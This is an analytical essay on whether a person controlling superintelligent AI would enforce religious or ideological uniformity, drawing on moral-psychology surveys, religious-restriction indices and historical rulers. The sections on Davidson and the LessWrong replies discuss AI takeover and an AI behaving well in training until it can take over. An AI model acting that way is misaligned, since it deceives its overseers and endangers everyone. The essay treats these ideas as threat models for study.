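Binding values may determine what people want to enforce, or they may only strengthen people's commitment to their group's norms. In the first case, a person who holds them will object to unchastity or disobedience whatever her group thinks. In the second, the result depends on those norms, so a controller from a church that treats freedom of conscience as sacred might be especially determined to leave other people alone.

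The Italian studies by Kosic and colleagues are indirectly relevant here. Participants rated how common corruption, theft, tax evasion and four other problems were in Italian society. They also estimated how likely they were to act honestly in five situations, for example by leaving a phone number after damaging a parked car or by paying a doctor more to get a receipt.

Binding values reliably predicted honest choices only among people who thought these problems especially common. In that group, people who scored one standard deviation higher on binding values were more inclined to act honestly, by 0.29 standard deviations in the first study and 0.38 in the second. How well concern for care and fairness predicted honest choices did not depend on how people saw Italian society.

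Four of the five situations involved tax, which neither of the main questionnaires lists among its binding concerns. This fits the idea that binding values amplify norms from other sources. If so, they seem to amplify what the group says is right rather than what its members do, since people who copied their compatriots would have cheated more when they thought cheating was common. But paying tax can also show loyalty to one's country and respect for its laws, in which case binding values already included a reason to pay. The damaged car fits that explanation less well, but Kosic and colleagues averaged all five situations into one score, which doesn't separate the car from the tax situations.

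The evidence is thin in other ways. The participants were students' friends and acquaintances, the choices were hypothetical, and the statistical model for the first study explained only 7 per cent of the variation in answers. Even participants in the "less common" group typically rated the problems above 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, so the results can't show how binding values work in a society people consider honest.

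The studies also didn't measure participants' views on how outsiders should live. Kosic and colleagues cite other research that links binding values to prejudice against migrants, but that link doesn't show whether people with these values want their rules to apply to everyone. A person who dislikes foreigners may want to keep them out of the country without wanting to change how they live.

A better test would compare people who have equally strong binding values but whose groups teach different things about outsiders. The Pew surveys can't do this because they didn't measure binding values, but the contrast between Egypt and Pakistan is suggestive. Large majorities of Muslims in both countries wanted sharia as the law of the land, yet supporters in Egypt were more than twice as likely to want it for non-Muslims. If that gap comes from what people in each country learn about how to treat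 outsiders, then a controller's religious education would predict her plans for outsiders better than her purity score would.

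## Uniformity imposed in the name of care, equality or liberty

A controller who cares mainly about suffering, equality or freedom can also want to change how other people live. She may even have fewer qualms about forcing them, because she thinks she is helping them. If these values lead to enforced uniformity as easily as the binding values of loyalty, authority and purity do, there is little reassurance in a controller who doesn't hold the binding values.

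### How other values can justify force

Care can be used to justify paternalism, which means forcibly overriding people's choices for their own good. A controller who hated suffering might ban alcohol and boxing, or take children from parents whose way of life she considered harmful. Australian governments took many Aboriginal children from their families well into the twentieth century, often under "protection" laws and through officials called Protectors. Racism also motivated these removals, but describing them as welfare made them easier to defend.

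Care can even be a reason to impose religious uniformity. Augustine defended the use of Roman law against a rival church in North Africa partly because he thought it kind to frighten people out of an error that would damn them. Leaving unbelievers alone looks heartless to someone who is sure they will suffer forever.

Someone who puts equality first may object to private schools, inheritance and eventually much of what parents teach their children, because these let some families pass on advantages. She may also see titles, distinctive dress and separate schools as ways for groups to set themselves above others. Abolishing these distinctions would make people more alike as well as more equal.

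Even a controller who values liberty has to decide what to do about communities that don't. Suppose a strict religious group teaches its daughters little besides housework and shuns anyone who leaves. If the controller does nothing, the girls will grow up with few real choices. If she closes the group's schools and sends the girls to her own, she may end a way of life that most of the adults want.

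Care and liberty give a reason for restraint, since coercion makes people suffer and takes away their freedom. Equality gives less reason, because everyone can be equally unfree. But all three may lead more readily than the binding values to the third step, wanting the rules to cover outsiders. The kosher laws bind only Jews, whereas hardly anyone thinks cruelty is wrong only for members of their own group. A person who wants rules against cruelty enforced will usually want them enforced everywhere, and most people would sometimes agree, as they do about the worldwide ban on slavery.

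### Hoxha's ban on religion

Enver Hoxha, Albania's communist ruler from 1944 until his death in 1985, banned religion in the name of an egalitarian ideology. About seven in ten Albanians came from Muslim families, and most of the rest were Orthodox or Catholic. In February 1967 Hoxha called for a campaign against religion and backward customs. Groups of young people pressed communities to give up their mosques and churches. Within months the authorities had closed all of them, more than 2,000 in total, and turned many into warehouses, cinemas or sports halls.

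A decree in November 1967 ended the legal standing of Albania's religious communities, and the 1976 constitution declared that the state recognised no religion. The penal code of 1977 set prison terms of three to ten years for religious propaganda. Albanians also had to change names that officials considered ideologically unsuitable, including religious ones. During Ramadan and Lent, officials reportedly handed out food forbidden by the fasts in schools and factories to see who would refuse it.

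The egalitarian aims seem to have been real. The regime had recently cut the highest salaries and abolished ranks in the army, and the 1967 campaign also attacked child betrothal and the subordination of women. Hoxha imposed an ideology and, through names and food, a way of life.

### Whether obedience did the work

Someone who thinks the binding values are the real danger can reply that Hoxha's Albania was full of them. The party demanded loyalty and punished dissent. Hoxha called the party's edict on women's rights "sacred", and he liked to repeat a nineteenth-century poet's line that the religion of Albanians is Albanianism. As a nationalist, he was also suspicious of faiths with ties to Turkey, Greece and Italy. On this reading, the regime used equality in its slogans but relied on loyalty and authority to compel people.

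This is probably not the whole explanation. By the early 1950s the regime had made the religious communities pledge loyalty to the state and had forced the Catholic Church to break with the Vatican. Most other communist governments settled for churches they could control. If Hoxha had wanted only obedience, obedient clergy should have been enough. He went further, probably because his ideology held that religion was false and oppressed people. Still, a ruler who demands total loyalty may see any god as a rival, even if the clergy obey.

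One way to tell the two readings apart is to look at how a ruler treats loyal people who break the rule, such as a party veteran who prays in secret. A ruler who mainly wants loyalty has a reason to overlook the prayers that a ruler who mainly wants to end religion lacks. Another way is to ask people who want equality imposed whether they value obedience to anyone outside their own cause. If they don't, they probably value obedience only as a means to equality.

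The reply can also become true by definition. Anyone who forces others to conform has to demand obedience. If demanding obedience is enough to count as holding binding values, then everyone who imposes uniformity holds them, and the claim no longer helps us judge a controller in advance.

### Authoritarians on the left

Psychologists have long argued about whether left-wing authoritarians exist in any numbers in Western countries. Bob Altemeyer, who developed the standard measure of right-wing authoritarianism, compared them to the Loch Ness monster. Costello, Bowes and colleagues (2020), in *Clarifying the Structure and Nature of Left-Wing Authoritarianism*, a paper that a journal published in 2022, set out to find them. They began with 108 statements and revised them over several rounds, using six samples with more than 7,000 people in all. The final index has 39 statements in three groups:

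- Revolutionary aggression is the wish to overthrow the established order and punish those in power, by violence if necessary.
- Anti-conventionalism combines rejection of traditional values with contempt for conservatives.
- Top-down censorship is the wish for governments and institutions to silence offensive or hateful views.

Some of the statements are about enforced uniformity. One is that old-fashioned values need to be abolished, and another is in favor of letting the government shut down right-wing websites. A third begins "If I could remake society" and puts the most privileged people at the very bottom, which is close to asking what someone would do as a single controller.

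Costello and colleagues correlated left-wing and right-wing authoritarianism separately with dozens of other traits and attitudes, then compared the two sets of correlations. In a sample of 834 people chosen to resemble the American population, the two sets matched at .73, where 1 would be a perfect match. Controlling for political ideology raised the match to .93. So unusually authoritarian people on the left seem to differ from others on the left in much the same way that unusually authoritarian conservatives differ from other conservatives.

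In an experiment, participants saw a made-up Facebook profile that they believed belonged to another participant. They then chose eleven puzzles for this person, who could win $35 by solving them all in ten minutes. On average, they chose sets that would take 9.7 minutes when the profile matched their own politics and 13.7 minutes when it clashed, so the typical person with opposing politics had little chance of winning. People on the left and right did this to about the same extent.

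Participants with higher scores for left-wing authoritarianism favoured allies over opponents more strongly, and this accounted for 9.6 per cent of the variation in puzzle difficulty. But most of the spite in this experiment was ordinary partisanship, since the figure fell to 1.8 per cent after controlling for political ideology. For right-wing authoritarianism, it fell from 8.6 per cent to 0.2 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

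The index partly measures left-wing ideology, much as the right-wing scale partly measures social conservatism. Some of its statements express fairly ordinary left-wing opinions, for example that the law should require schools to teach about the country's history of racism. Before controlling for ideology, the correlations for anti-conventionalism were often opposite in sign to those for right-wing authoritarianism. Several statements also express contempt for conservatives, so any link between the index and hostility to conservatives is partly circular.

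Few people on either side seem to want dictatorship. The same 834 people said, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would sign two left-wing and two right-wing petitions against individual rights and freedom of expression and belief. The averages were about 2.0 for the left-wing petitions and 2.4 for the right-wing ones, although the sample had twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The petitions may not have been equally extreme. Costello warns in PsyPost's *Large study indicates left-wing authoritarianism exists and is a key predictor* (2021) that the research doesn't show the two kinds of authoritarianism to be equally common or equally dangerous.

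In *The curious case of left-wing authoritarianism*, Conway, McFarland and colleagues try to reconcile those who doubt that left-wing authoritarianism exists with those who believe it does. They suggest that an ideology's norms sometimes conflict with the processes that make individuals authoritarian. For instance, someone who favours obedience and punishment might join a movement whose members pride themselves on defying authority. The movement's norms could then restrain that person, or at least make their authoritarianism harder to detect.

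A scale designed for revolutionaries may also be of little use for understanding a single controller, who already commands everything. Costello and colleagues follow Altemeyer in defining left-wing authoritarianism by opposition to the established hierarchy, whatever the person's economic views. They point out that Stalinists in the Soviet Union defended the established system, as right-wing authoritarians do in the United States. By this definition, Hoxha was a left-wing authoritarian as a wartime partisan and stopped being one when he took power.

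The data bear on whether the desire for uniformity reflects binding values even when people justify it by other values. Left-wing and right-wing authoritarianism had nearly identical links with political intolerance but markedly different links with valuing conformity, which the survey described in terms such as obedience, politeness and honouring parents and elders. We would expect this if people on the left can want uniformity without valuing obedience in general. The evidence is weak because the comparison does not seem to have controlled for politics and, as Costello and colleagues acknowledge, the conformity question may have right-wing content.

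Costello goes further, saying that ideology is secondary and that "you're an authoritarian first" (Emory University, 2021). If he is right, a controller's authoritarianism matters more than whether she prioritizes purity or equality. But surveys of this kind show only which traits occur together, not which comes first.

### Whether left and right are equally intolerant of opponents

Many older studies found that conservatives were more prejudiced than liberals. In *Worldview conflict and prejudice*, Brandt and Crawford (2020) object that those studies mostly asked about groups that are left-wing or associated with left-wing causes. To see whether liberals are more tolerant in general, researchers also have to ask them about groups they are likely to dislike, such as Christian fundamentalists.

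At about the same time, three research teams independently compared how intolerant liberals and conservatives were of each other. One asked Americans whether activists for and against abortion should be allowed to hand out leaflets on college campuses. Another asked whether discrimination against left-wing and right-wing protesters, including damage to their property, could be justified. The third used a national survey that had people rate how warmly they felt towards many groups. All three found that each side was intolerant of the other, and none found signs that conservatives were more so. In *The Ideological-Conflict Hypothesis*, the teams jointly concluded that the two sides had similar levels of intolerance.

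Brandt later estimated how the gap between liberals and conservatives depends on the group they are judging, using ratings of 24 groups in the 2012 survey:

gap in prejudice = 0.022 − 1.420 × perceived conservatism of the group

Perceived conservatism runs from −0.5 to 0.5, with 0 for a group seen as politically neutral. The gap is the prejudice of the most conservative respondents minus that of the most liberal, as a share of the whole prejudice scale, so a positive gap means the conservatives are more prejudiced. The gap is about 0.45 for a fairly liberal group at −0.3, about −0.40 for a fairly conservative group at 0.3, and close to zero for a neutral group. The formula also worked well on four other datasets, where it predicted prejudice better than a group's social status did.

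Muslims were the clearest exception. Americans see them as fairly conservative, so the formula predicts more prejudice from liberals, but conservatives were more prejudiced against them. Brandt and Crawford suggest that conservatives may see Islam as a rival conservative belief system. If so, a devout controller enforcing religious uniformity might be especially hostile to people who are just as devout about a different faith.

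Other data point to some asymmetry. PsyPost's *More intelligent people are more ideologically intolerant than their less intelligent counterparts* (2021) describes an analysis of 972 Americans surveyed in 1988 and 1989, in which conservatives disliked liberals more than liberals disliked conservatives. People with extreme views on either side were more intolerant. But that survey is old, and a more recent sample in Costello and colleagues' research showed almost no difference: 179 right-leaning people scored 0.08 of a standard deviation higher on political intolerance than 256 left-leaning people. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen right-leaning person would score higher than a randomly chosen left-leaning person about 52 times in 100.

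Most of these studies measure dislike, not a wish to impose anything. The leaflet questions come closer to measuring support for ideological uniformity, because they are about whether opponents may speak. But equal willingness to silence opponents on a campus doesn't show that left and right would impose uniformity to the same extent if they had unlimited power.

### Fanaticism and the liberal exception

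Some writers on risks to the long-term future think the main danger is fanaticism, whatever values it serves. They describe a fanatic as someone who is certain they know the truth, divides the world into good and evil, and will use any means to win. On this view, a Nazi who had some doubt about his beliefs would be less dangerous than a typical one, because he might change his mind. Strong moral conviction alone doesn't make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King had radical aims for his time, but he built coalitions and rejected violence.

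This explains why people with the same values can treat dissenters differently. It also fits some of Costello and colleagues' results, since revolutionary aggression correlated above .45 with dogmatism after they controlled for ideology. But the theory is partly circular. If a willingness to use any means is part of what makes someone a fanatic, it is not surprising that fanatics use force. Certainty is more useful as a warning sign, because we could look for it in a person before she had power. The theory also leaves a role for purity, since its supporters think fanatics draw on disgust and treat their values as too sacred for compromise.

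Critics object that people who consider themselves reasonable and benevolent have also imposed their order on others, and cite Indonesia as one example. The United States and its allies backed General Suharto, who took power there in the 1960s, as part of their defence of the free world against communism. His government banned the spread of Marxist ideas. It also expected every citizen to register an officially recognised religion, whereas Albania banned religion altogether. In the 1980s it made all social organisations adopt the state ideology, Pancasila, as their sole basis.

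Defenders of the fanaticism theory reply that anti-communism had itself become fanatical, and that Western governments betrayed liberal principles when they supported such regimes. Critics point out that communists can say much the same about Stalin. The defenders' better answer is that liberal democracies can expose and correct some of their wrongs through a free press, courts and elections. But these safeguards depend on institutions, not on anyone's personal values. A single controller with sincerely liberal beliefs would answer to no court or electorate, so nobody could stop her if she decided that some community had to be freed from its own traditions.

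## From survey averages to the conduct of one ruler

A single controller's values could fall almost anywhere in her country's range. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) gives MFQ-1 scores for 1,282 Norwegians, used as a human baseline for language models. On each foundation's scale of 6 to 36, the averages were 26.7 for care, 22.0 for authority, 21.6 for loyalty and 20.0 for purity, so the typical Norwegian puts care well ahead of the binding values.

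An estimated one in eight of the Norwegians surveyed have a higher average score on the three binding foundations than on care. This estimate is based on the spread of the scores and the correlations between them, and it assumes that the scores follow bell curves. Measurement error exaggerates the spread, and correcting for it lowers the estimate to about one in fourteen. If the sample is representative of the country, that is still some 300,000 adults.

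### Drawing a controller by lot

The survey by Silver and colleagues allows a similar calculation for religious nationalists, people who want their faith to shape their country's identity, leadership and laws. A controller drawn by lot from a country's adults would have a 46 per cent chance of being a religious nationalist in Indonesia and a 6 per cent chance in the United States.

Nobody will draw the controller by lot, and the way she gains power changes these odds:

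odds after selection = odds in the population × relative chance of gaining sole power

The relative chance is how many times more likely a religious nationalist is to gain sole power than someone else in the same country. In the United States the odds in the population are 6 to 94. If religious nationalists are three times as likely as other Americans to gain sole power, the odds become 18 to 94, a probability of about 16 per cent that the ruler is a religious nationalist. If they are a third as likely, the probability falls to about 2 per cent. The same two assumptions give 72 and 22 per cent for Indonesia.

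An Indonesian controller whose route to power disfavoured religious nationalists would therefore be only slightly more likely to be a religious nationalist than an American controller whose route favoured them. Religious nationalists make up a far larger share of the population in Indonesia, but fairly modest selection on the way to power nearly cancels that difference.

Nobody knows how strong the real filter is, or even whether it favours or disfavours religious nationalists. It might disfavour them if the controller comes from a technology company that mostly attracts secular people, and favour them if she is a general in an army that sees itself as the defender of the nation's faith. The survey also left out China, one of the countries most likely to build a superintelligent AI.

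### Davidson's argument about who seizes power

Davidson applies the same reasoning to character. His case that human takeover might be worse than AI takeover begins by comparing people and AI systems in general. Evolution favoured people who were selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life still rewards such selfishness to some extent. Developers, however, can choose what an AI learns from, monitor it closely, and reward only behaviour they approve of. He therefore expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a random person would.

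The relevant comparison is between the people who would seize power and the AI systems that would, because neither group is a random sample. In this comparison, the spread of values matters as much as the average.

Suppose we could score values on a scale where people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that only those who score below −1 would seize power. The people who seized it would average about −1.5. Now suppose that AI systems have a better average than people, 1, but a standard deviation of 2. The AI systems that seized power would average about −2.1, which is worse than the people who did. If the standard deviation among people were also 2, the people who seized power would average about −2.3, which is worse than the AI systems. These numbers are invented, but they show that which group's rulers would have worse values can depend on how widely values vary within each group.

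Davidson points out that we know much less about what future AI systems will value than about what people value. That favours the wider spread for AI, and so counts against his conclusion. He gives two reasons not to weigh this too heavily. First, whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law and cooperation than on their long-term goals, so an AI that took over might be very disobedient without having terrible values otherwise. Second, he doubts that AI systems would care about anything truly alien, because he thinks people and AI systems pick out the same high-level concepts in the world.

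People vary massively in how moral they are, and Davidson expects seizing power to select strongly for bad traits. He thinks that anyone who seized power for himself and a small group would probably have dark triad traits, which are narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate people (Machiavellianism). Such a person might be vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI. He also thinks an AI would be more competent and less likely to make enormous mistakes, although a human who took its advice could do as well.

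He has doubts about some of this. Future AI systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness, which could leave them with goals of little value to anyone. Many people with dark traits also behave badly because they benefit from it, and a ruler with advanced technology and abundant resources would benefit less. He calls the piece a rough research note, and it contains no data on people who have seized power.

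None of this concerns loyalty, authority or purity in particular. A narcissist may not care about anyone's chastity and still want everyone to praise him. If selection works as Davidson expects, the single controller may be less likely to be a sincere moralist and more likely to be a man who demands personal devotion. Religious uniformity would then be less likely than the surveys suggest, but ideological uniformity centered on devotion to the ruler might be more likely.

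### Replies on LessWrong

Several commenters in the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's piece thought he was too optimistic about AI. One argued that his view is right only if it is easy to give an AI the values its makers want, and that newer training methods, which reward results, are likely to make this harder. Another argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns a high reward until it has a chance to take over. If so, the kindness of AI systems so far is poor evidence about what they would do with power.

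A further objection was that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, whereas an unaligned AI could have any of many goals that would lead to extinction. This is probably the most important consideration in the overall comparison, because extinction removes any chance that people will outlive a bad regime.

A critic of this objection answered that no human has ever had that much power. Conquerors have mostly needed other people, which may be why they were sometimes nice to them. The critic thought it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he hadn't needed other people and could have replaced anyone he liked. The first commenter replied that, beyond their physical needs, people mostly want others to feel or behave in certain ways towards them, which requires other people to exist.

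That may be true, but it is not very comforting, because wanting other people to behave in certain ways is what leads to enforced uniformity. The same exchange included unconditional love and "everyone cowering in fear" as examples of what a ruler might want from people.

Another commenter suggested that a dictator would mostly make life worse for people near him, because few people, and especially few power-seekers, have strong preferences about what happens in other galaxies. Someone objected that this was obviously wrong, since most people have political beliefs about how others ought to live. Both could be right about different rulers. A ruler who wants flattery may not care how people live in places he will never visit, but one who thinks blasphemy is wrong everywhere has a reason to forbid it even in distant galaxies.

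One reply listed motives that people have for hurting each other, including religious dogma, the preservation of traditions and the reinforcement of hierarchy. An AI would probably lack most of these unless someone gave them to it. An unaligned AI therefore seems less likely than a human to care how people pray, which counts in its favour only if it leaves people alive.

Some disagreements were about the spread of values. One commenter thought that human and AI takeovers had fairly similar ranges of outcomes, partly because they were sceptical about the average person's values and considered death preferable to what some people would do to others. Another pointed out that which humans might take control depends on how well a company guards its AI. With good security, they are the people who already run the company or its government. Otherwise, the controller may be someone able and willing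 to break into a large corporation, and the commenter expected such a person to be worse than the typical AI that seized power.

### Rulers who only use the language

The kind of ruler Davidson describes might talk constantly about God and country without caring about either. People who value loyalty and authority are presumably more willing to obey someone who seems to share those values. Where many voters want a leader of their own religion, even an ordinary politician has a reason to look devout.

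Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had been largely secular, but in 1993 he launched what he called the Faith Campaign. Over the next few years the campaign restricted alcohol, expanded religious teaching and introduced amputation as a punishment for theft. Historians still disagree about whether he had become more religious or wanted support in a country impoverished by war and sanctions, but the punishment was the same whatever his motive.

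Over a longer period, the difference might matter to the people he ruled. A cynic can settle for outward conformity and drop a rule when it becomes too burdensome to enforce, while a believer may think that God cares about prayers said in secret and that no sacrifice is too great. But a believer's creed may also restrain her. If it teaches that forced conversions are worthless, she has a reason, which a cynic lacks, to leave unbelievers alone.

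The difference could be greater for a single controller. Cynics profess religion to win over soldiers, officials and voters, but a cynic who commands a superintelligent AI may not need any of them. She could then stop pretending and stop enforcing the religion's rules, unless she had come to enjoy making people obey. A believer would still have her original reason to enforce them.

There is very little direct evidence of what the likeliest controllers really believe. Heads of state and the leaders of AI companies seldom, if ever, publish answers to moral questionnaires. Observers have to rely on speeches and policies, which leaders choose with an audience in mind. For example, Newsweek's *Map Shows Countries With Most Limits on Religion* reports that Donald Trump set up a commission to study threats to religious freedom, and that his administration invoked religious liberty in connection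 with airstrikes on militants in Nigeria. A president might do both out of a deep belief in freedom of conscience or mainly to please religious voters.

Company leaders are even harder to judge. Most have never governed a country, so they have no record of how they treat citizens who disagree with them. A chief executive may tolerate every religion among his staff because he needs good engineers, so his tolerance is weak evidence of what he would do if he didn't depend on anyone.

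### Purity and restrictions on religion

Governments leave a record of how they treat religion. Pew Research Center's *More Countries Had Elevated Levels of Social Hostilities Involving Religion in 2023* (2026) scores 198 countries and territories from 0 to 10, using 20 indicators of how officials, laws and policies restrict religion. These restrictions include banning a group's worship, outlawing religious clothing, and using public money to favour or punish religious groups. Scores of 6.6 or more, which only the top 5 per cent of countries reached in 2007, count as very high. Pew Research Center's *Restrictions on religion rose in most regions in 2023* (2026) reports a worldwide median score of 3.0.

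The table lists the scores from Pew Research Center's *Government restrictions on religion around the world in 2023* next to the average purity scores Atari and colleagues found in eleven of their nineteen countries.

| Country | Average purity (1 to 5) | Government restrictions (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.19 | 7.7 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.98 | 7.4 |
| Nigeria | 3.80 | 4.6 |
| Russia | 3.25 | 7.7 |
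| France | 3.09 | 5.5 |
| Belgium | 3.01 | 2.8 |
| Colombia | 2.98 | 1.4 |
| Mexico | 2.81 | 4.4 |
| Japan | 2.63 | 1.3 |
| New Zealand | 2.58 | 0.9 |
| Ireland | 2.51 | 1.1 |

The two columns tend to rise together, with a correlation of about .8, or about .65 without Egypt and Saudi Arabia. These eleven countries include the highest and lowest purity scores of the nineteen, which tends to strengthen a correlation, and the purity averages are only roughly comparable. Something other than purity could also explain the pattern. According to Newsweek, the Middle East and North Africa has had the highest restrictions of any region every year since the index began, so any effect of that region's distinctive politics will look like an effect of purity.

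The three sub-Saharan countries in the survey don't fit the pattern well. A straight line through the eleven countries would put Nigeria at about 6.5 for restrictions, nearly two points above its actual score. Kenya also has a high purity average, and nearly a third of its adults are religious nationalists, yet it scores only 2.5 for restrictions. South Africa scores 1.1, the same as Ireland. About four-fifths of the South African respondents were Christian, and Christians in the nineteen countries averaged 3.21 for purity. If South Africans are roughly typical, their government also restricts religion less than their values would suggest.

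Sweden (3.6) and Germany (4.0) restrict religion more than Kenya does, although they have almost no religious nationalists. Germany's score rose by a full point in a single year, though German values can't have changed much in that time. The score rose partly because authorities in several cities and airports stopped Jehovah's Witnesses from using display carts for their literature.

Nigeria's score for its government also leaves out much of the intolerance shown by private people and groups. Pew Research Center has a separate index for religious hostility of this kind, which includes mob violence, terrorism and harassment. Nigeria scores 9.0, the highest of the world's 25 most populous countries. Some of the people behind that violence might impose much more if they controlled the state. We also can't assume that a ruler from a country with a comparatively restrained government would be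 restrained herself, because that government may be held back by courts, elections or a lack of money.

China is the reverse case, scoring 0.1 for private hostility and 9.1 for government restrictions, the highest of any country on the government index. Its ruling Communist Party is officially atheist. Newsweek attributes the score to extensive state controls, including restrictions on religious education, surveillance of worshippers and alleged repression of Uyghur Muslims in Xinjiang. Two other communist states, Vietnam (7.3) and Laos (6.7), also score very high. None of the three took part in the nineteen-country survey, so we can't compare their purity averages with those of the countries that did. But a government can evidently restrict religion severely without appealing to religious purity.

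Albania scores 1.8, slightly below the United States. The index doesn't go back to Hoxha's time, but a state that had closed every mosque and church would surely have scored near the top. Albanians' values may have changed since then, but the more obvious explanation for the difference is that Albania no longer has that government.

Religion News Service's *Government restrictions and social hostility towards religion are often linked* (2024) also points to the type of government. It describes 32 countries, including China, where the government restricts religion heavily even though hostility from private people and groups is no more than moderate. The Economist's Democracy Index rates most of these countries as undemocratic. Pew's report suggests that such governments may control religion as part of a wider restriction of civil liberties. If so, the authorities there may care less about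 what people believe than about preventing any organisation from escaping their control.

The index is an imperfect measure of enforced uniformity. Singapore scores a very high 6.7 but has large communities of several religions. A government's score can also rise if it subsidises one church while leaving the others open. The index does not cover political doctrine or non-religious rules about how to live. It also has no score for North Korea, which must come closer to enforced uniformity than almost anywhere else.

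### Four cases of great power

A single controller would have more freedom to act than almost any modern government. Rulers who answered to few people are a closer comparison, though there is no good way to choose a fair sample of them.

In October 1685 Louis XIV of France revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had given Protestants limited toleration since 1598. He banned their worship, ordered the destruction of their churches, and gave their pastors two weeks to convert or leave. He forbade other Protestants to emigrate, though perhaps 200,000 did. For several years before the revocation, soldiers had lodged in Protestant homes and mistreated the families until they converted.

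Louis plainly cared about obedience and thought that a kingdom should have one faith. It is less clear that he cared about purity, which the MFQ-2 measures partly with questions about chastity. He became more devout in the 1680s, but he had openly kept mistresses for years. He also did not impose his religion everywhere he ruled. The revocation did not extend to the Lutherans of Alsace, whom international treaties protected.

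The Taliban are a clearer example of the worry. In August 2024 they published a morality law approved by their supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, a religious scholar whose decisions are final. It requires women to cover their faces in public, forbids them to sing or read aloud there, and regulates the length of men's beards. Inspectors can detain offenders for up to three days. Rules about modesty and sex are central to purity as MFQ-2 measures it. Until August 2021 the same Afghans lived under a government with no such law, so their values alone can't explain the change.

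Akbar, who ruled the Mughal Empire in India from 1556 to 1605, also expected great obedience. His closest followers vowed to give up property, life, honour and religion for him. Yet he abolished a tax on non-Muslims, invited Hindus, Jains, Zoroastrians and Jesuits to debate at his court, and made "peace with all" a principle of government. He had been less tolerant as a young man, when he celebrated the bloody capture of a Hindu fortress as a triumph over infidels. Even his later tolerance could mean imposing one group's rules on another, since he restricted the killing of cows, which Muslims were otherwise free to eat.

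Genghis Khan and his first successors killed enormous numbers of people who resisted them, but they usually let those who submitted keep their religion, and they exempted many clergy from taxes. They came to believe that Heaven had given them the right to rule the world, and they demanded obedience from everyone without requiring everyone to worship as they did. They did not always tolerate other people's customs, however. Genghis's son Chagatai is said to have enforced Mongol rules on slaughtering animals so harshly that Muslims did not dare to kill a sheep openly in their own way.

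Louis, Akbar and the Mongol khans all seem to have put great weight on loyalty and authority, but only Louis tried to give his subjects a single religion. Akbar alone is probably enough to show that a ruler can demand absolute obedience without demanding a shared faith, but these cases can't show how often that happens. Someone arguing the opposite could replace Akbar with his great-grandson Aurangzeb, who brought back the tax on non-Muslims in 1679.

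None of these men filled in a questionnaire, so we infer what they valued largely from what they did. If the morality law is our reason for thinking that Akhundzada puts purity first, we can't treat the law as evidence that putting purity first leads to such laws. Private letters or a record from before a ruler took power would help, but what survives often comes from people who hoped to gain from flattering or discrediting him.

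A ruler's convictions are also hard to separate from his need for support. Akbar was a Muslim ruling a Hindu majority, and Hindu princes commanded some of his armies. The Mongols were few and relied on conquered peoples to run much of their empire. Both had practical reasons to let people worship as they liked, and we can't tell how either would have behaved if they hadn't needed help.

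## What superintelligent AI would change

### Why rulers have put up with dissent

Rulers have often tolerated religions they disliked because stamping them out would have taken too many resources. The economists Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama make this case for Europe in their book *Persecution and Toleration* (2019). In an earlier paper, *Legal Centralization and the Birth of the Secular State* (2012), they argue that early medieval rulers persecuted little because they lacked the courts and officials to impose a single standard of belief, not because they were especially tolerant. The authorities in western Europe executed nobody for heresy between 383 and 1022. Monarchies first burned large numbers of heretics in the thirteenth century, once they had central courts and professional administrations.

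Toleration came later, when states tried to suppress people who could resist. French courts tried several thousand heretics in the 1540s and 1550s, but by then Protestants were becoming an organised national movement. In 1562 the crown decriminalised their beliefs.

Rulers also needed their subjects' money and skills. Koyama (2021), in *The Institutional Foundations of Religious Freedom*, describes how French ministers protected a Jewish community because they hoped its merchants would help finance a war with Spain. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism, far more Protestants fled than his ministers had expected, and their expertise helped transform the textile industry in Prussia. By the 1720s the authorities in Paris had stopped enforcing the anti-Protestant laws. In the Ottoman Empire, by contrast, the Yazidis had no strong foreign protectors and little economic value to the state, and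 suffered occasional persecution.

Motives are hard to establish from cases like these. Prussia's ruler profited from the refugees, but Koyama also cites an older study that attributes the ruler's toleration to religious principle.

In Johnson and Koyama's formal model, a government chooses A, the share of its people to treat as heretics, so as to maximise:

net benefit = F(A) − K(A)

Let F be the legitimacy a government gains by persecuting heretics to uphold an official faith, and K the cost of persecuting them. Each additional heretic persecuted adds less to F and more to K than the one before, so the government stops when the next would add as much to K as to F. Suppose, with invented formulas, that F is 2A − A² and K is 19A², where A is the share of the population persecuted. The best share for the government is then 5 per cent. If persecution becomes ten times cheaper, that share rises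 to about 34 per cent.

In the model, a more varied population also pushes a ruler towards tolerance. For example, beliefs might lie along a line, with 95 per cent of people in each of two equally large regions within about 2 units of the local norm. If the two norms are 6 units apart and one government sets a standard halfway between them, it has to tolerate everything within about 4.6 units of that standard to keep the share of heretics at 5 per cent. A controller who ruled the whole world would have the most varied population possible, so she would have to tolerate a great deal or persecute a great many people.

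### A rule for when a ruler enforces a norm

A cruder rule, which is only an illustration, covers a single norm such as a religious fast. A ruler enforces the norm when:

value she places on conformity > cost of enforcement + cooperation lost

When people flee, rebel or work badly, the controller loses their cooperation, including taxes, labour and military service. Suppose she values universal fasting at 50, but would lose 40 by enforcing it and another 60 through lost cooperation. She leaves people alone because the total loss of 100 exceeds 50. If AI then reduces each of these losses to 5, the total falls to 10 and she enforces the fast, even though her values haven't changed.

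The table applies the same invented costs to four rulers.

| Ruler | Value placed on outsiders' conformity | Before AI (cost 100) | After AI (cost 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zealous | 120 | Enforces | Enforces |
| Fairly keen | 50 | Tolerates | Enforces |
| Mildly keen | 12 | Tolerates | Enforces |
| Indifferent | 0 | Tolerates | Tolerates |

An indifferent ruler would have no reason to enforce uniformity even if AI made it effortless, because she would gain nothing from it. A controller whose rules apply only to members of her own group might use AI to make those members observe a fast while leaving everyone else free to eat.

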